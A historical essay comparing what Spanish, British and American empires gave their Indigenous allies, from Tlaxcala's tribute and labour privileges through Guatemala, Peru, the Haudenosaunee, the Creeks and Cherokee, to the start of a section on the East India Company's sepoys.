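In 1670 officials presented another new register to the commoners as a cut from 5 pesos to 2. The commoners took it as a victory over the cabildo, and the officials arrested the indigenous governor, who opposed the register. The officials then based it on more people than the province had, and the charge soon rose. Spanish collectors were no more honest than the cabildo. In 1642, while Spanish collectors controlled the province's tribute chest, a Spanish governor lost his post over 8,000 missing pesos.

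### Labour for Puebla and Mexico City

On paper the Tlaxcaltecs were also exempt from labour drafts outside their province, but Gibson found that this privilege did not take effect either. Like their neighbours, they had to work in the valley of Atlixco, south-west of Puebla, and on Puebla's cathedral. Before the end of the sixteenth century the cathedral was supposed to receive a hundred Tlaxcaltec labourers a week. In 1585, the year of the perpetual exemption, the cabildo complained to the viceroy that several of its own towns were not sending their share. In 1640 the cathedral's superintendent of works was still demanding 60 or 70 men a week.

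Mexico City required more labor. The city stood in a lake and flooded badly in 1607 and 1629, so the colonial government brought in workers from other provinces to dig drainage channels. A witness testified in 1630 that Tlaxcala's cabildo had been sending 500 men every two weeks for five months, and that many were dying from overwork and poor conditions. In 1640 the governor reported that so many had died that Tlaxcala could not fill its quota, and officials carried the shortfall over from month to month. That year nobles and commoners petitioned together against the drafts, with the cabildo's support.

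Tlaxcaltecs did once use the privilege successfully against the cabildo. In 1646 more than a hundred people from several towns refused to repair the fountain and arcades in the main square of Tlaxcala's capital. They said they had to haul stone from Puebla with their own carts and oxen, for no pay. The cabildo replied that it did pay and that towns had always helped with public works. The protesters produced royal orders that forbade anyone to exact unpaid labour from Tlaxcaltecs, and the colony's court for indigenous people upheld their case. The king lost nothing from the ruling. Officials preferred commoners to have fewer obligations to their lords so that they could pay the king in full.

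### The colonists who went north

One group of Tlaxcaltecs could ask for terms before doing what the Crown wanted. Spaniards were struggling to hold the Gran Chichimeca, the dry country north of central Mexico, against its nomadic peoples. In 1560 the viceroy asked Tlaxcala for 1,000 married men to settle the region and offered them freedom from tribute, but the cabildo refused.

Tlaxcala later agreed to send 400 families. Guzmán Ortiz dates this to 1584, but historians usually put their departure in 1591. The Crown offered them ten or twelve years without tribute. The colonists wanted more, and in a memorial they asked for the privileges Tlaxcala had spent sixty years obtaining: freedom from tribute, political autonomy, towns separate from those of the Spaniards, and a ban on cattle ranches nearby.

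Historians dispute what the Tlaxcaltecs received for giving up hundreds of their people. Guzmán Ortiz, relying on a later book by Martínez Baracs, reports that the Crown gave only two years' upkeep and a very small reduction in labour service. Martínez Baracs thought this was apparently all they gained. Her judgement may be more accurate for the province, which lost the families, than for the colonies those families founded.

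One of these was San Esteban, next to the Spanish town of Saltillo, some 700 kilometres north of Tlaxcala. The historian Silvio Zavala's list of documents about Tlaxcaltecs in Saltillo's municipal archive includes the proceedings of a 1669 lawsuit to protect "the natives of the town of San Esteban de Tlaxcala". Nearly eighty years after the migration, the colonists still had their own town and name, as they had asked, but the lawsuit suggests that somebody was encroaching on what they had.

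The colonists' bargaining position had been better than the home province's in one respect, because the Crown could not hold the frontier without settlers and still needed them after they arrived. But the nobles of the cabildo decided whether families would go, and the settlers bore the risk. Gibson thought some Tlaxcaltecs joined the northern expeditions to escape conditions at home.

### What remained at independence

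Spain kept its promise of 1535 that Tlaxcala would belong to no one but the Crown, and the province stayed out of encomienda until Spanish rule ended in 1821. Its territory and cabildo also survived, though both were challenged.

The most serious threat to Tlaxcala's territory that Martínez Baracs describes came in 1654, when Spanish landowners around Huamantla asked the Audiencia to separate their district from Tlaxcala and give it a Spanish magistrate, and offered the king 4,000 pesos. Some indigenous officials there supported them. On 20 February the Crown's attorney approved the separation, but he wanted at least 12,000 pesos for it and as much again if Huamantla was to have the rank of a Spanish town.

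Four days later one of the Audiencia's judges, Pedro de Oroz, advised the viceroy to refuse Huamantla's request. He wrote that the Tlaxcaltecs had earned noble privileges and freedom from tribute by their services in the conquest. Since the Crown had broken the exemption and they were paying so much, he argued, it would be unjust to grant the request. The viceroy rejected it in April.

The cabildo had thus used one broken promise to argue that another should be kept. The decision also stopped a sale that an official had already approved. But Oroz appealed to an old debt, not to anything Tlaxcala might do if the viceroy ignored him. The sacrifice was also small, since 12,000 pesos was less than the province paid each year in the reconocimiento and the 1593 tax combined.

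Tlaxcala's privileges also made life harder for Spanish governors. An anonymous colonial guide to official posts put Tlaxcala in the top class for profit but warned that the job was undesirable because the Indians caused trouble over their privileges. A governor had to be tactful. He could make money by advancing cash or goods to indigenous producers, but while officials elsewhere often forced this trade on people, the Tlaxcalans allowed it only as a favour.

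The cabildo's independence was weaker. In 1585 the king ordered that only Tlaxcalan nobles could serve as its governors and officers. But in 1599 the viceroy began appointing the governor himself, and by the early seventeenth century, according to Gibson, the governors were mestizos (people of mixed Spanish and indigenous descent), many of them from outside Tlaxcala.

In 1681 the Crown included seven of Tlaxcala's privileges in its law code for the Americas. One required the indigenous governors to be natives of the province. Another allowed Tlaxcaltecs to write to the king without interference from the viceroy or the courts. The cabildo probably used this right within ten years to ask yet again for freedom from tribute, in the petition that Guzmán Ortiz edited.

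By then the nobles were unlikely to back a request with force. In 1692 maize ran short after bad harvests, and a crowd attacked the Spaniards in the capital and set fire to the palace. The cabildo supported the Spanish governor. It told the king that drunken commoners, most of them outsiders, were responsible, and that their crime should not count against its long record of loyalty.

Tlaxcaltecs kept presenting their old papers into the nineteenth century. The Newberry Library's collection *Concessions and privileges granted to the Tlaxcalan Indians by the Spanish monarchs* dates from 1732–1808, when Spain's new Bourbon dynasty was cutting back the privileges of towns. According to Bustamante López's *Los propios y bienes de comunidad en la provincia de Tlaxcala*, the Crown set up an office in 1766 to control the finances of Spanish cities and indigenous communities, and over the next two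 decades drew up rules for how they managed their property.

In the 1780s the Crown also grouped its provinces into larger units called intendancies, and Puebla, which was much richer, seemed certain to absorb Tlaxcala. The cabildo had less success defending the province's money, but it fought to keep Tlaxcala separate and won. Martínez Baracs considers this Tlaxcala's greatest political success.

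Independence removed the king the Tlaxcaltecs had petitioned for nearly three centuries. Pérez Ramírez (2026) explains in *Mi tierra mi sustento* that the new republic made Tlaxcala a territory in 1824, rather than a state, because it was small, thinly populated and too poor, and that the government annexed it to the Department of Mexico in 1835. Tlaxcala is a state today, and its borders closely resemble those of the territory the Tlaxcaltecs held before the Spaniards came. In *Breve historia de Tlaxcala*, Rendón Garcini attributes this to their long defence of the territory, first by war against the Aztecs, then by alliance with the Spanish Crown and finally by legal and political struggle with the republic.

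## Other allies in Spanish America, 1521–1650

Tlaxcala kept its council and stayed out of encomienda, but it continued to pay tribute under other names. How good a reward this was depends partly on what other allies received for similar service. The closest comparison is Huejotzingo, a neighbouring state that joined Cortés early and sent men on many of the same campaigns.

### Huejotzingo's tribute

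After Tenochtitlan fell, Huejotzingo became part of Cortés's estates and its people owed him tribute, according to World History Commons. In 1529 and 1530, while he was away, colonial administrators took far too much from them. Cortés sued when he came back, and the town joined his suit. *Huexotzinco Codex, 1531*, from the Library of Congress, describes a surviving part of the town's testimony, eight sheets of native paper that record the goods and services it had supplied as tribute. The case reached Charles V in 1538, and he ordered the return of two-thirds of what the administrators had taken.

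Huejotzingo had an unusually strong partner in this case, since Cortés's own income was presumably at stake, and the ruling went against officials, not against the Crown's own tribute. By 1560 royal officials were assessing the town for 14,800 pesos a year, plus maize, to be paid to the Crown. It had previously paid 2,050 pesos, a rate set by Salmerón, a judge of the Audiencia, who had found the town struggling to deliver sixty pieces of gold a year from a province that had no gold. The new sum was about seven times the old one and nearly twice what Tlaxcala would later owe under the tax of 1593.

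The council of Huejotzingo protested to Philip II in its *Letter to the King of Spain*. It claimed that the town's lords had fought in person, carried wounded Spaniards on their backs, and provided wood and pitch for the boats used against Tenochtitlan, and that their men had then marched to Michoacán, Pánuco, Oaxaca and Guatemala. The council also attacked Tlaxcala, whose people, it said, had fought Cortés for fifteen days, run away in later battles and resisted the friars until many of their high nobles were burned. It said Huejotzingo had done everything willingly.

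Other sources contradict some of the council's claims. The council declared that its men were the only ones who went along on all these conquests. But Francisco Oçelote, a Tlaxcaltec veteran who testified in 1564, remembered 400 men from Huejotzingo in the army that gathered for Guatemala, alongside 800 from Tlaxcala and 1,600 from Tepeaca. His testimony supports Huejotzingo's claim that it served there, but not that it served alone. The council also claimed that its ancestors had never paid tribute to anyone, but the letter's modern editors describe the town as suffering under Aztec domination in the fifteenth century.

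Huejotzingo's lords wrote that Cortés had told them many times he would speak for them to the king, and that they had relied on this. "But perhaps before you he forgot us," they told the king. Cortés had been dead for thirteen years. Nobody in the town had ever stood before the king, and the council said it could not pay for the boat or the food on the journey. Unlike Tlaxcala, whose embassies had brought home signed decrees, Huejotzingo had only Cortés's private promise, and its appeal failed.

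Tlaxcala's embassies explain only part of why it fared better than Huejotzingo. It was also larger, and Cortés had needed it more. Both eventually paid tribute, but Tlaxcala, unlike Huejotzingo, had protection against being granted to an encomendero and a record that later officials had to address.

### Mexican conquerors in Guatemala

Allies who moved away from home had a different problem: they had to persuade officials that they were conquerors at all. The historian Laura Matthew has studied those who settled in Central America. Her chapter in Matthew and Oudijk's collection shows that Pedro de Alvarado's invasion of 1524 grew as it moved south. A chronicler counted about 300 allies, but this may include only the men who left Mexico City with Alvarado on 6 December 1523. Thousands more, including Zapotecs and Mixtecs from southern Mexico, joined on the way.

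Even this army needed another ally to beat the K'iche', the strongest Maya state in the highlands. The Kaqchikel, a rival Maya people, supplied an equal number of warriors. In July 1524 Alvarado founded the first Spanish capital at their city, Iximche', and granted the first encomiendas. Within months the Kaqchikel rebelled against his demands for gold and his mistreatment of them.

The Kaqchikel revolt hurt the Spaniards, who retreated with their Mexican allies to a garrison near Quezaltenango, and the Kaqchikel kept up a guerrilla war until 1530. But they do not seem to have gained better terms by it. The revolt made the Mexicans more valuable to the Spaniards, who brought in reinforcements under Alvarado's brother Jorge in 1527. One Spaniard later estimated that this force included 3,000 to 5,000 Nahuas (speakers of Nahuatl, the language of central Mexico). Because the Spaniards had a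 second ally to rely on, the Kaqchikel could still harm them for breaking their promises but could not force them to honor those promises.

The Mexican soldiers' largest colony was at Ciudad Vieja, near the Spanish capital, and others settled in Honduras and El Salvador. The Crown exempted indigenous conquerors from encomienda and labour service in 1532 and confirmed the order in 1543, but by 1547 the settlers were writing to the king about mistreatment. *Por ser valientes* (Matthew, 2015) follows the lawsuit that followed these complaints.

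In January 1564 two leaders of Ciudad Vieja asked for permanent freedom from tribute and forced labour for all the Mexican conquerors of Central America and their descendants. They presented a probanza, the form Spanish conquistadors used for such claims, with testimony from 22 Spaniards and seven Nahuas. One of the leaders, Francisco de Oñate, was a Tlaxcaltec noble who complained that he had lost his inheritance at home while looking after Spanish interests in Guatemala. A year later the governor sent the file to the Council of the Indies, which governed the colonies from Spain, and ordered the petitioners to pay tribute like their neighbours in the meantime. A delegation went to Mexico City to protest in 1566. The Council ruled against the petitioners in February 1571.

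They appealed, and in 1573 produced a second probanza of 388 pages. In its questionnaire they argued that conquerors could not be made tributaries, because nobles and conquerors owed no tribute under the laws of Castile and had owed none in the empires the petitioners came from. They also asked witnesses to confirm that the indigenous conquerors had all been warriors and lords and had married according to the rules of the Church. One witness, Francisco de la Cueva, was Alvarado's son-in-law and a former governor. In 1576 a similar petition came from Mérida, the Spanish capital of Yucatán.

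The first probanza had come to include some Maya allies because Spanish witnesses kept mentioning them, but the second left them out. A witness from Cholula said that the Indigenous conquerors were cleverer and abler than the other Indians, and deserved better because they had conquered the country. The leaders of Ciudad Vieja had apparently decided that their claim would be stronger if fewer people shared it. Their Kaqchikel neighbours, who wrote to the king in the 1570s that they too had helped in the conquest, were now competing with them.

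Matthew finds a sense of betrayal in the second file and thinks its questions sometimes sound desperate. The answer came almost fifty years later, when the men who had marched with Alvarado must all have been dead. In 1622 the Mexicans of Ciudad Vieja won exemption from part of the tribute that the local Maya paid.

The reward was still valuable. *El náhuatl y la identidad mexicana en la Guatemala colonial* (Matthew, 2000) describes relief from most of the tribute and some of the compulsory labour, and the right to march as a militia in the annual parade of the royal banner. Richardson (2013), reviewing *Memories of Conquest*, Matthew's later book on the town, writes that people who could prove their descent paid only a fraction of what others did. In 1798 a local writer still described them as a class apart from other Indians and deserving special legal protection. The privileges ended after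 roughly two hundred years, when the legal distinctions behind them were abolished in the nineteenth century. The descendants gave up Nahuatl and stopped regarding themselves as Indians.

Unlike Tlaxcala's complete exemption, the tax reduction given to a few hundred colonists and their descendants was honoured. A partial award to a small town cost the treasury little, so there may have been no reason to evade it. It also gave one group of Indians a lasting interest in being different from the rest. Matthew (2012) writes in *Memories of Conquest* that the settlers remembered the invasion as a joint affair and were proud of their part in it, and that these memories explained and justified their superior position. Colonial officials had little cause to discourage this view. Military leverage cannot explain the award, because the Council refused the request while some of the veterans were still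 alive and the Crown granted part of it after they had died.

### Peru: the Huanca and their accounts

The Spaniards reached Peru just after a civil war between two Inca brothers, and peoples the Incas had conquered quickly changed sides. The Huanca lived in the Mantaro valley around Jauja, on the road between the coast and the Inca capital, Cuzco. They helped Francisco Pizarro in 1533 and supplied Spanish armies through the Inca revolt of 1536 and the Spaniards' own civil wars, which lasted until 1554. Jauja was briefly the Spanish capital of Peru, until Pizarro moved the capital to Lima in 1535.

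Between 1558 and 1561 their lords went before the Audiencia in Lima with quipus, the knotted cords on which Andean officials recorded numbers, and had them read aloud while a scribe wrote down the contents in Spanish. The cords listed, campaign by campaign, the porters, llamas, maize, cloth, firewood and other goods that the valley had provided since Pizarro's arrival, as well as what Spaniards had looted. Waldemar Espinoza Soriano, a Peruvian historian, published the files in the early 1970s.

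No Mexican ally in this period made as exact a claim, with quantities for particular armies. The detailed records did little to secure repayment, because the allies had no way to enforce the claim. The best-known award was a coat of arms, which Philip II gave in 1564 to Felipe Guacrapaucar, a lord's son who had travelled to Spain to press the case. The valley as a whole went on paying tribute, which suggests that conquerors did not leave such debts unpaid simply because they had lost track of them.

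In 1981 the historian Steve Stern proposed an explanation for this pattern based on Huamanga, the province south-east of the Huanca. He argued that the early alliances there were real and benefited both sides. Local peoples wanted to be free of Inca rule and gain an advantage over their neighbours. The Spaniards who held them in encomienda were few, the Incas still had a rebel kingdom in the mountains nearby, and nobody could collect tribute or labour without the native lords. Encomenderos therefore had to bargain with the lords and do them favours. The lords quickly learned to use Spanish markets and courts.

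In Stern's account, the arrangement broke down partly because of its success. Spaniards wanted more every decade, above all labour for the mines after rich deposits of silver and then mercury were found in the region in the early 1560s. Meanwhile, disease was reducing the number of people who could do the work. Communities had also come to depend on Spanish patrons and judges in their quarrels with each other, which made it harder to resist together. In the 1560s many people in Huamanga turned to a religious movement, Taki Onqoy or "dancing sickness", whose preachers promised that the Andean gods would defeat the Christian one and told their followers to shun everything Spanish.

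The alarm did not restore the old terms. In the 1570s the viceroy Francisco de Toledo moved people into new towns, posted Spanish magistrates over them and organised compulsory rotating labour for the mines. The state could now get workers without relying so heavily on the goodwill of particular lords. The commitment problem here played out over forty years, with no single victory after which the Spaniards broke their promises. Each new demand tested how much the Spaniards still needed their allies.

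Stern's account explains Peru better than Guatemala, where the allies' position was poor while they were still useful and improved long afterwards. It also describes a single region where mines made native labour exceptionally valuable, whereas Tlaxcala had no silver.

### The Cañari guards of Cuzco

The Cañari, from what is now southern Ecuador, had suffered badly at the hands of the Inca Atahualpa in the civil war, and they joined the Spaniards early. Some of them already lived around Cuzco. When the Incas besieged about 200 Spaniards in the city in 1536, this group fought on the Spanish side under Francisco Chilche.

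In the 1570s Viceroy Toledo exempted the Cañari of Cuzco from tribute and the labour draft, and in return they served the city's Spanish magistrate as guards and messengers. Their descendants still held this position in the seventeenth century. The Cañari who stayed in Ecuador had also helped the Spaniards, but most of them paid tribute like other Indigenous people.

The contrast within one people is the nearest thing in Spanish America to a test of whether staying useful preserved a privilege, and in this case it did. The test is imperfect because Chilche had personal ties to the Spaniards that lords in Ecuador may have lacked. The privilege was also more a return for continuing service than a reward for past help. A Spanish magistrate in a city full of Incas wanted guards who disliked the Incas. The guards needed him just as much, because their neighbours regarded them as traitors, so they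 could hardly have threatened to change sides. The exemption lasted because it suited the Spaniards and never required them to give up anything they wanted more.

| Ally | Claim | Award | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huejotzingo | Relief in 1560 from a tribute seven times the old rate | None; in 1538, a refund of two-thirds of an earlier overcharge | The old rate had lasted from the 1530s to about 1560 |
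| Mexican settlers at Ciudad Vieja, Guatemala | Permanent freedom from tribute and forced labour (1564 and 1573) | A much reduced tribute and some relief from labour | 1622 to the nineteenth century |
| Huanca of Peru | Reward for men and goods supplied since 1533 | A coat of arms for one lord's son in 1564 | Tribute continued throughout |
| Cañari of Cuzco | Reward for service in war and as guards | Freedom from tribute and the labour draft | 1570s into the seventeenth century, at least |

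## Allies between rival empires in North America, 1701–1838

Two powers competed for the help of the Haudenosaunee of North America for roughly sixty years, compared with about a year for Tlaxcala, if Cuauhtémoc's offer was genuine. The Haudenosaunee were a confederacy of five nations, the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca, whom the French called Iroquois. They lived south of Lake Ontario, between English New York and New France, the French colony on the Saint Lawrence River. Each colony wanted their trade and their warriors, and feared losing both to the other.

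### Two settlements in one summer

The Haudenosaunee reached this position after losing a war. Between 1687 and 1696, French-led armies burned the towns of all of the Five Nations except the Cayuga. Richter's *Cultural Brokers and Intercultural Politics* describes the fighting as a near-total disaster for the Five Nations, whose English friends gave them little help.

In the summer of 1701, the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) made agreements with both France and England. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Great Peace of Montreal, 1701*, the French agreed on 4 August to let them trade freely and buy French goods at a reduced price. In return, the Haudenosaunee accepted a French settlement at Detroit and promised to stay neutral in any war between England and France. At Albany, New York's main fur-trading town, they gave the English king a deed to their beaver-hunting lands around the Great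 Lakes, which measured about 800 by 400 miles. They expected the Crown to protect their hunting there forever.

The meaning of the deed is disputed. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Treaties of Peace and Neutrality (1701-1760)* describes it as a sale in exchange for protection and hunting rights. Hopkins's chapter *Confronting Imperial Expansion* (2025), in the book *Iroquoia*, argues that the leaders never gave up control and were asking the English to guard their access. The leaders risked little because competition between the empires had already made the land dangerous to hunt.

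Hopkins sees the settlements as skilful diplomacy that brought more than forty years of relative peace. Other historians doubt that the Haudenosaunee were in control. Richter points out that neutrality was a French demand, and that the fighting stopped only when the confederacy accepted it. The Canadian Encyclopedia adds that the peace left New France free to expand militarily for half a century. Francis Jennings argued that the English exaggerated Iroquois power over other nations because it suited their claims. For example, a New York official's map of 1727 labelled the Great Lakes region as country conquered by the Five Nations, which implied that it belonged to their English protectors.

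The sceptics are probably right about 1701 itself, when the Haudenosaunee accepted the terms available to a defeated side. How they used those terms over the next few decades is better evidence that they had leverage.

### What the two empires paid

In the spring of 1711 some Onondaga leaders accepted a large French present of weapons and ammunition and let the French build a fortified trading house near their village. A few weeks later Peter Schuyler arrived from New York to object. Other Onondaga leaders complained to him about the price of English gunpowder, accepted a present of weapons and clothing, and let his men pull the building down. When New York's governor, Robert Hunter, proposed an English fort there in 1712, the Onondaga refused. They kept European forts out of their country until the mid-1720s.

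This comes closer to passing the third test than anything Tlaxcala won from the Crown. Hunter wanted a fort but did not get one, probably because insisting on one would have driven the Onondaga towards the French.

The Seneca, farther west, invited both sides in. In 1716 they let an English agent trade at Irondequoit Bay on Lake Ontario, where French traders were already working. By the end of the summer the Seneca were offering the French exclusive trade if a blanket cost no more than two elk skins and a gun no more than three.

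Allies did not always get what they asked for. The French built a blockhouse near Niagara Falls in 1720. Teganissorens, an Onondaga leader, had asked the English to stop them because a French post there would divert western traders who had been stopping at Onondaga for food and shelter, but New York did not have enough soldiers. When the Onondaga finally asked for an English post near their village, the governor put it at Oswego, two days away by canoe.

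The Mohawk, who lived closest to Albany, broke their neutrality and joined English expeditions against Canada in 1709 and 1711. They asked for a fort as protection against French revenge and got one in 1712. The fort also attracted settlers. By 1715 there were 580 German colonists along Schoharie Creek, as many as the whole Mohawk population of the main valley.

War raised the price of Haudenosaunee help. From 1746 William Johnson, a trader and landowner in charge of New York's Haudenosaunee warriors, paid ten pounds for the scalp of an enemy male over sixteen and twenty pounds for a prisoner. *Iroquoia*'s chapter *Haudenosaunee Communities and Imperial Warfare, 1744–1763* describes how the Mohawk war leader Gingegoe earned 500 pounds for his party in July and August 1747. In 1755 New York set aside only 170 pounds for presents to the entire confederacy, which by then included a sixth nation,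 the Tuscarora.

Warriors could ask for more when Britain was losing. After the French took Oswego in August 1756, they wanted cash in advance on top of their daily wages. Johnson recorded nearly 20,000 pounds of expenses for Indian affairs between March 1755 and October 1756, yet only two Onondaga men helped the British during the siege of Oswego.

The Seneca got the best bargain. They had about 1,000 fighting men and lived near a French fort. In 1756 the Seneca town of Kanadesaga persuaded Johnson to build it a fort, which housed a blacksmith, and he sent corn when food was short. In December 1757 Seneca leaders asked for another smith and a trader, and said they had plenty of furs because their young men had not been to war. The British commander, Lord Loudoun, told Johnson to send both but would not allow the sale of guns.

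The Mohawk did much more of the fighting and received a good deal of cash and clothing for it, but they lived among New York's settlers and depended on Johnson. The army's cattle ate their corn, and officials refused to remove squatters from their land. Another nation in the same confederacy, which could more easily turn to the French, gave less help and kept more control of its country.

### Amherst's cuts and Pontiac's War

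In August 1760 more than 1,300 allies, including Haudenosaunee warriors and their families, travelled with Johnson on the British campaign against Montreal. Jeffery Amherst, the commander-in-chief, already wanted them to go home because the women and children were eating his supplies. When Montreal surrendered in September, the allies had helped defeat France, the rival that had given Britain a reason to pay them.

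Hopkins writes that Haudenosaunee men then lost the leverage they had used to earn cash and provisions. Amherst wanted Johnson to restrict their weapons and ammunition, yet he expected former allies to support themselves by hunting and the fur trade, which required ammunition. He also cut the presents that Indian leaders regarded as part of any alliance. This came during famine and epidemics in some towns, according to a Macmillan history text.

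In May 1763 the Ottawa leader Pontiac attacked Fort Detroit, and nations from the Great Lakes to western New York joined the war. Most had been allies of France, though some Senecas also fought. Greenspan, writing for the History channel, counts a dozen British forts attacked and eight captured. Macmillan's *Pontiac's Rebellion and the Proclamation of 1763* reports more than 400 British soldiers killed and 2,000 colonists killed or captured.

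Neither side could finish the war. The Lenape (also called Delawares) cut off Fort Pitt in western Pennsylvania until Colonel Henry Bouquet won the battle of Bushy Run in August 1763. *The Lenape Origins of an Independent America* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2020) describes a stalemate after the battle. Pontiac had hoped the French would come back, but in October a French commander in the Mississippi valley wrote to him that France had made peace, and Pontiac lifted the siege of Detroit.

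By early 1764 the Indians were short of ammunition and the British were short of money, according to Macmillan's *The American Promise*. London blamed Amherst for the war and recalled him, and his successor, Thomas Gage, handed out presents generously. The British had tried to save money by cutting back on presents. Indian nations made them abandon that policy without the help of a rival empire, by killing hundreds of soldiers and making the war cost more than the presents.

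### The Proclamation of 1763

On 7 October 1763 George III forbade his subjects to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains. Only the Crown could now buy land there from Indian nations. The king reserved the territory to them "as their Hunting Grounds" but avoided saying that they owned it.

The war helps explain when Britain issued the proclamation, but the idea of reserving land for Indians was older. At Easton, Pennsylvania, in 1758, Britain promised the Shawnee and Lenape not to settle beyond the Alleghenies, the mountains on the colony's western frontier. The Board of Trade, which advised the government on the colonies, recommended reserving the interior for Indians on 8 June 1763, before it could have heard of the attack on Detroit. In August, after learning of the attack, it asked for an immediate proclamation.

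It is harder to say how much saving money mattered. Lumen Learning's history course notes that Britain was keeping 10,000 troops in North America after the peace, and a boundary was a cheap way to prevent fighting they would otherwise have to deal with. Exploros' *Pontiac's War and the Proclamation of 1763*, a school lesson, lists cutting costs among London's aims, along with avoiding another war and keeping good relations with France's former trading partners. But these motives are hard to separate, because the expense officials most feared was another war, and they had just seen in Pontiac's War how much one could cost.

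The same shortage of money undermined the promise. *Iroquoia*'s next chapter, *Haudenosaunee Settlement Patterns and Subsistence Strategies in the Late-Colonial Period, 1763–1783*, explains that Britain did not send enough troops to enforce the line, and that settlers and land speculators repeatedly ignored it. New York's population grew from 65,000 in 1740 to 160,000 in 1770. Johnson reported that by the end of 1767 colonists had settled along the Mohawk River for more than 100 miles west of Albany.

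### Fort Stanwix and the Revolution

In the autumn of 1768 Johnson met the Six Nations and their dependants at Fort Stanwix to agree on a new boundary farther west. Their speaker told him that white people "will forget their agreements for the sake of our Lands". Johnson spent his evenings in private talks with influential chiefs. He offered the Oneida 500 dollars, and a present for each chief, if they moved their part of the boundary.

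The commentary in World History Commons' *Excerpts from the Treaty of Fort Stanwix (1768)* describes how the Haudenosaunee bargained once they could no longer threaten to side with France. Britain still knew that a war with them would be costly. They steered settlers away from most of their own country by selling their claims south of the Ohio River, which harmed the Shawnee, Lenape and other western nations. The boundary that Pontiac's War had helped to produce had lasted five years.

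The Mohawk, whose villages lay on the colonists' side of the new boundary, asked to keep them "so long as the sun shines". Within about ten years most had fled. During the American Revolution two powers again competed for the confederacy's support, but neither could protect its allies. Most Mohawks supported Britain and lost their farms, while many Oneidas and Tuscaroras supported the Americans and afterwards filed claims for wrecked houses and lost livestock. In 1779 George Washington sent three expeditions to destroy the towns and crops of the western nations.

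In the treaty of 1784 the United States promised to secure the Oneida and Tuscarora, its allies in the Revolutionary War, in the possession of their lands. Four years later, in 1788, New York State took all but about 300,000 of the Oneida's roughly six million acres.

### Horseshoe Bend and the Treaty of Fort Jackson

Farther south, the Creeks of Georgia and Alabama had also dealt with Britain, France and Spain. By 1813 they could turn only to a weak Spanish colony in Florida and whatever help Britain could send during its war with the United States. A civil war had broken out between the Red Sticks, who wanted to resist American expansion, and Creeks who preferred to live with it. The United States entered the war against the Red Sticks.

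On 27 March 1814 General Andrew Jackson attacked the Red Sticks' camp at Horseshoe Bend, a loop in the Tallapoosa River, with about 2,600 American soldiers, 500 Cherokees and 100 Lower Creeks. His cannon failed to break the log barricade across the neck of the loop. Cherokee warriors swam the river behind the camp, seized canoes and ferried others across to attack from the rear. Jackson's infantry then stormed the barricade, and more than 800 of about 1,000 defenders died.

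In April 1814 Thomas Pinckney, Andrew Jackson's superior, had sent word that the government would respect the claims of friendly Creeks when it took land to pay for the war. On 9 August, at Fort Jackson, Jackson made Creek leaders sign away about 23 million acres, roughly half their country, including land that belonged to his own allies. All but one of the chiefs who signed had been on the American side, since most surviving Red Sticks had fled to Florida. The allied chiefs protested, but Jackson insisted, partly because the cession would separate the Creeks from the Spanish and British on the Gulf coast, the other powers they could have turned to for support.

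Britain tried to help in the Treaty of Ghent, which ended its war with the United States in December 1814. The Americans agreed to restore the lands that hostile Indian nations had held in 1811. The American government maintained that this did not cover the Creeks, who had already made peace, and Britain did not press the matter.

The Cherokee did better for a few months. Part of the land that Jackson took was theirs, and in March 1816 a delegation to Washington got the government to recognise their claim. Jackson was furious, and by September he had negotiated a new treaty in which Cherokee chiefs sold the land south of the Tennessee River.

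President Jackson signed the Indian Removal Act in May 1830. In 1832 the Creeks gave up their remaining eastern territory in exchange for plots of land for individual families, and speculators obtained many of the plots by fraud. In 1836 the army began forcing the Creeks west. Several hundred Creek warriors were then fighting for the United States against the Seminoles in Florida, having been promised that their families could wait safely at home. White militia harassed the families, and the army moved them from their homes before the men returned.

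The Cherokee went to court. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory, but the federal government did not protect them. The judges could not enforce their ruling against an unwilling president, whereas the Spanish king could order his own officials to keep Tlaxcala out of encomienda. In 1835 a minority of Cherokees, including Major Ridge, who had fought at Horseshoe Bend, signed a removal treaty. Soldiers rounded up most of the nation in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 people died.

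### What a rival was worth

| Ally or opponent | What the conqueror delivered | How long it lasted | Whether it stopped him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haudenosaunee, 1701–60 | Trade, presents and war pay | About sixty years | Delayed forts, but not settlers |
| Nations in Pontiac's War | Renewed presents and a boundary | The boundary, five years | Reversed Amherst's cuts |
| Oneida | A guarantee of their land, 1784 | Four years | No |
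| Allied Creeks | No protection for their land, despite Pinckney's promise | Four months, from promise to cession | No |
| Cherokee | Recognition of their claim, 1816 | Six months | Only until the next treaty |

Adelman and Aron (1999), in *From Borderlands to Borders*, argue that rivalry between Britain, France and Spain let Indian peoples deflect the empires from their original plans, until nation-states with fixed borders replaced the contested zones. The cases here fit that account fairly well, but rivalry was not the only source of strength. The Seneca also had distance and numbers, and Pontiac's allies won concessions after France had gone. A rival empire did make gains easier to obtain. In 1757, for example, the Seneca got a smith and a trader by staying at home.

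Rivalry also did little to hold back settlers, because the two governments were competing for furs and warriors while the colonists wanted land. In the Mohawk valley, the English alliance led to the building of the fort that attracted settlers.

An ally's option of turning to a rival empire also depends on a war that others may decide. The Haudenosaunee as a whole would probably have been better off if New France had survived, yet many of them marched on Montreal. No single nation could have saved the French by staying at home, and Johnson paid the war leaders directly, in cash they could share among their followers.

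## What the East India Company's sepoys won and lost, 1757–1856

The British East India Company, a trading company that came to govern most of India, kept its local soldiers, called sepoys, on monthly wages for decades, whereas William Johnson had paid Haudenosaunee warriors by the campaign. The sepoys had European weapons and training. They enlisted individually, so no treaty set out what the Company owed them, but they had leverage because the Company had few other soldiers.

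The Company first hired Indian soldiers in 1686, but according to Herring, in *Military Origins of the Sepoy Mutiny*, they became important only during its wars with the French in the mid-eighteenth century. In 1757 its victory at Plassey put a friendly ruler on the throne of Bengal. The Company had more than 30,000 Indian soldiers by 1764. By early 1857 it had about 232,000, compared with some 45,500 Europeans.

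### Three armies

The Company ran its territory from Calcutta, Madras and Bombay, each with its own army. The Bengal army, based at Calcutta, was the largest, but few of its sepoys came from Bengal. Most came from villages farther up the Ganges, in Bihar and in Oudh, a kingdom the Company annexed only in 1856. David (2001), in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, describes a battalion raised in 1814–15 in which 78% of the men were Brahmins, the priestly caste, or Rajputs, the leading landowning and military caste. Officers preferred such men and asked sepoys going home on leave to bring back recruits from their own villages. A Bengal sepoy therefore served beside some of his relatives and had more in many other regiments.

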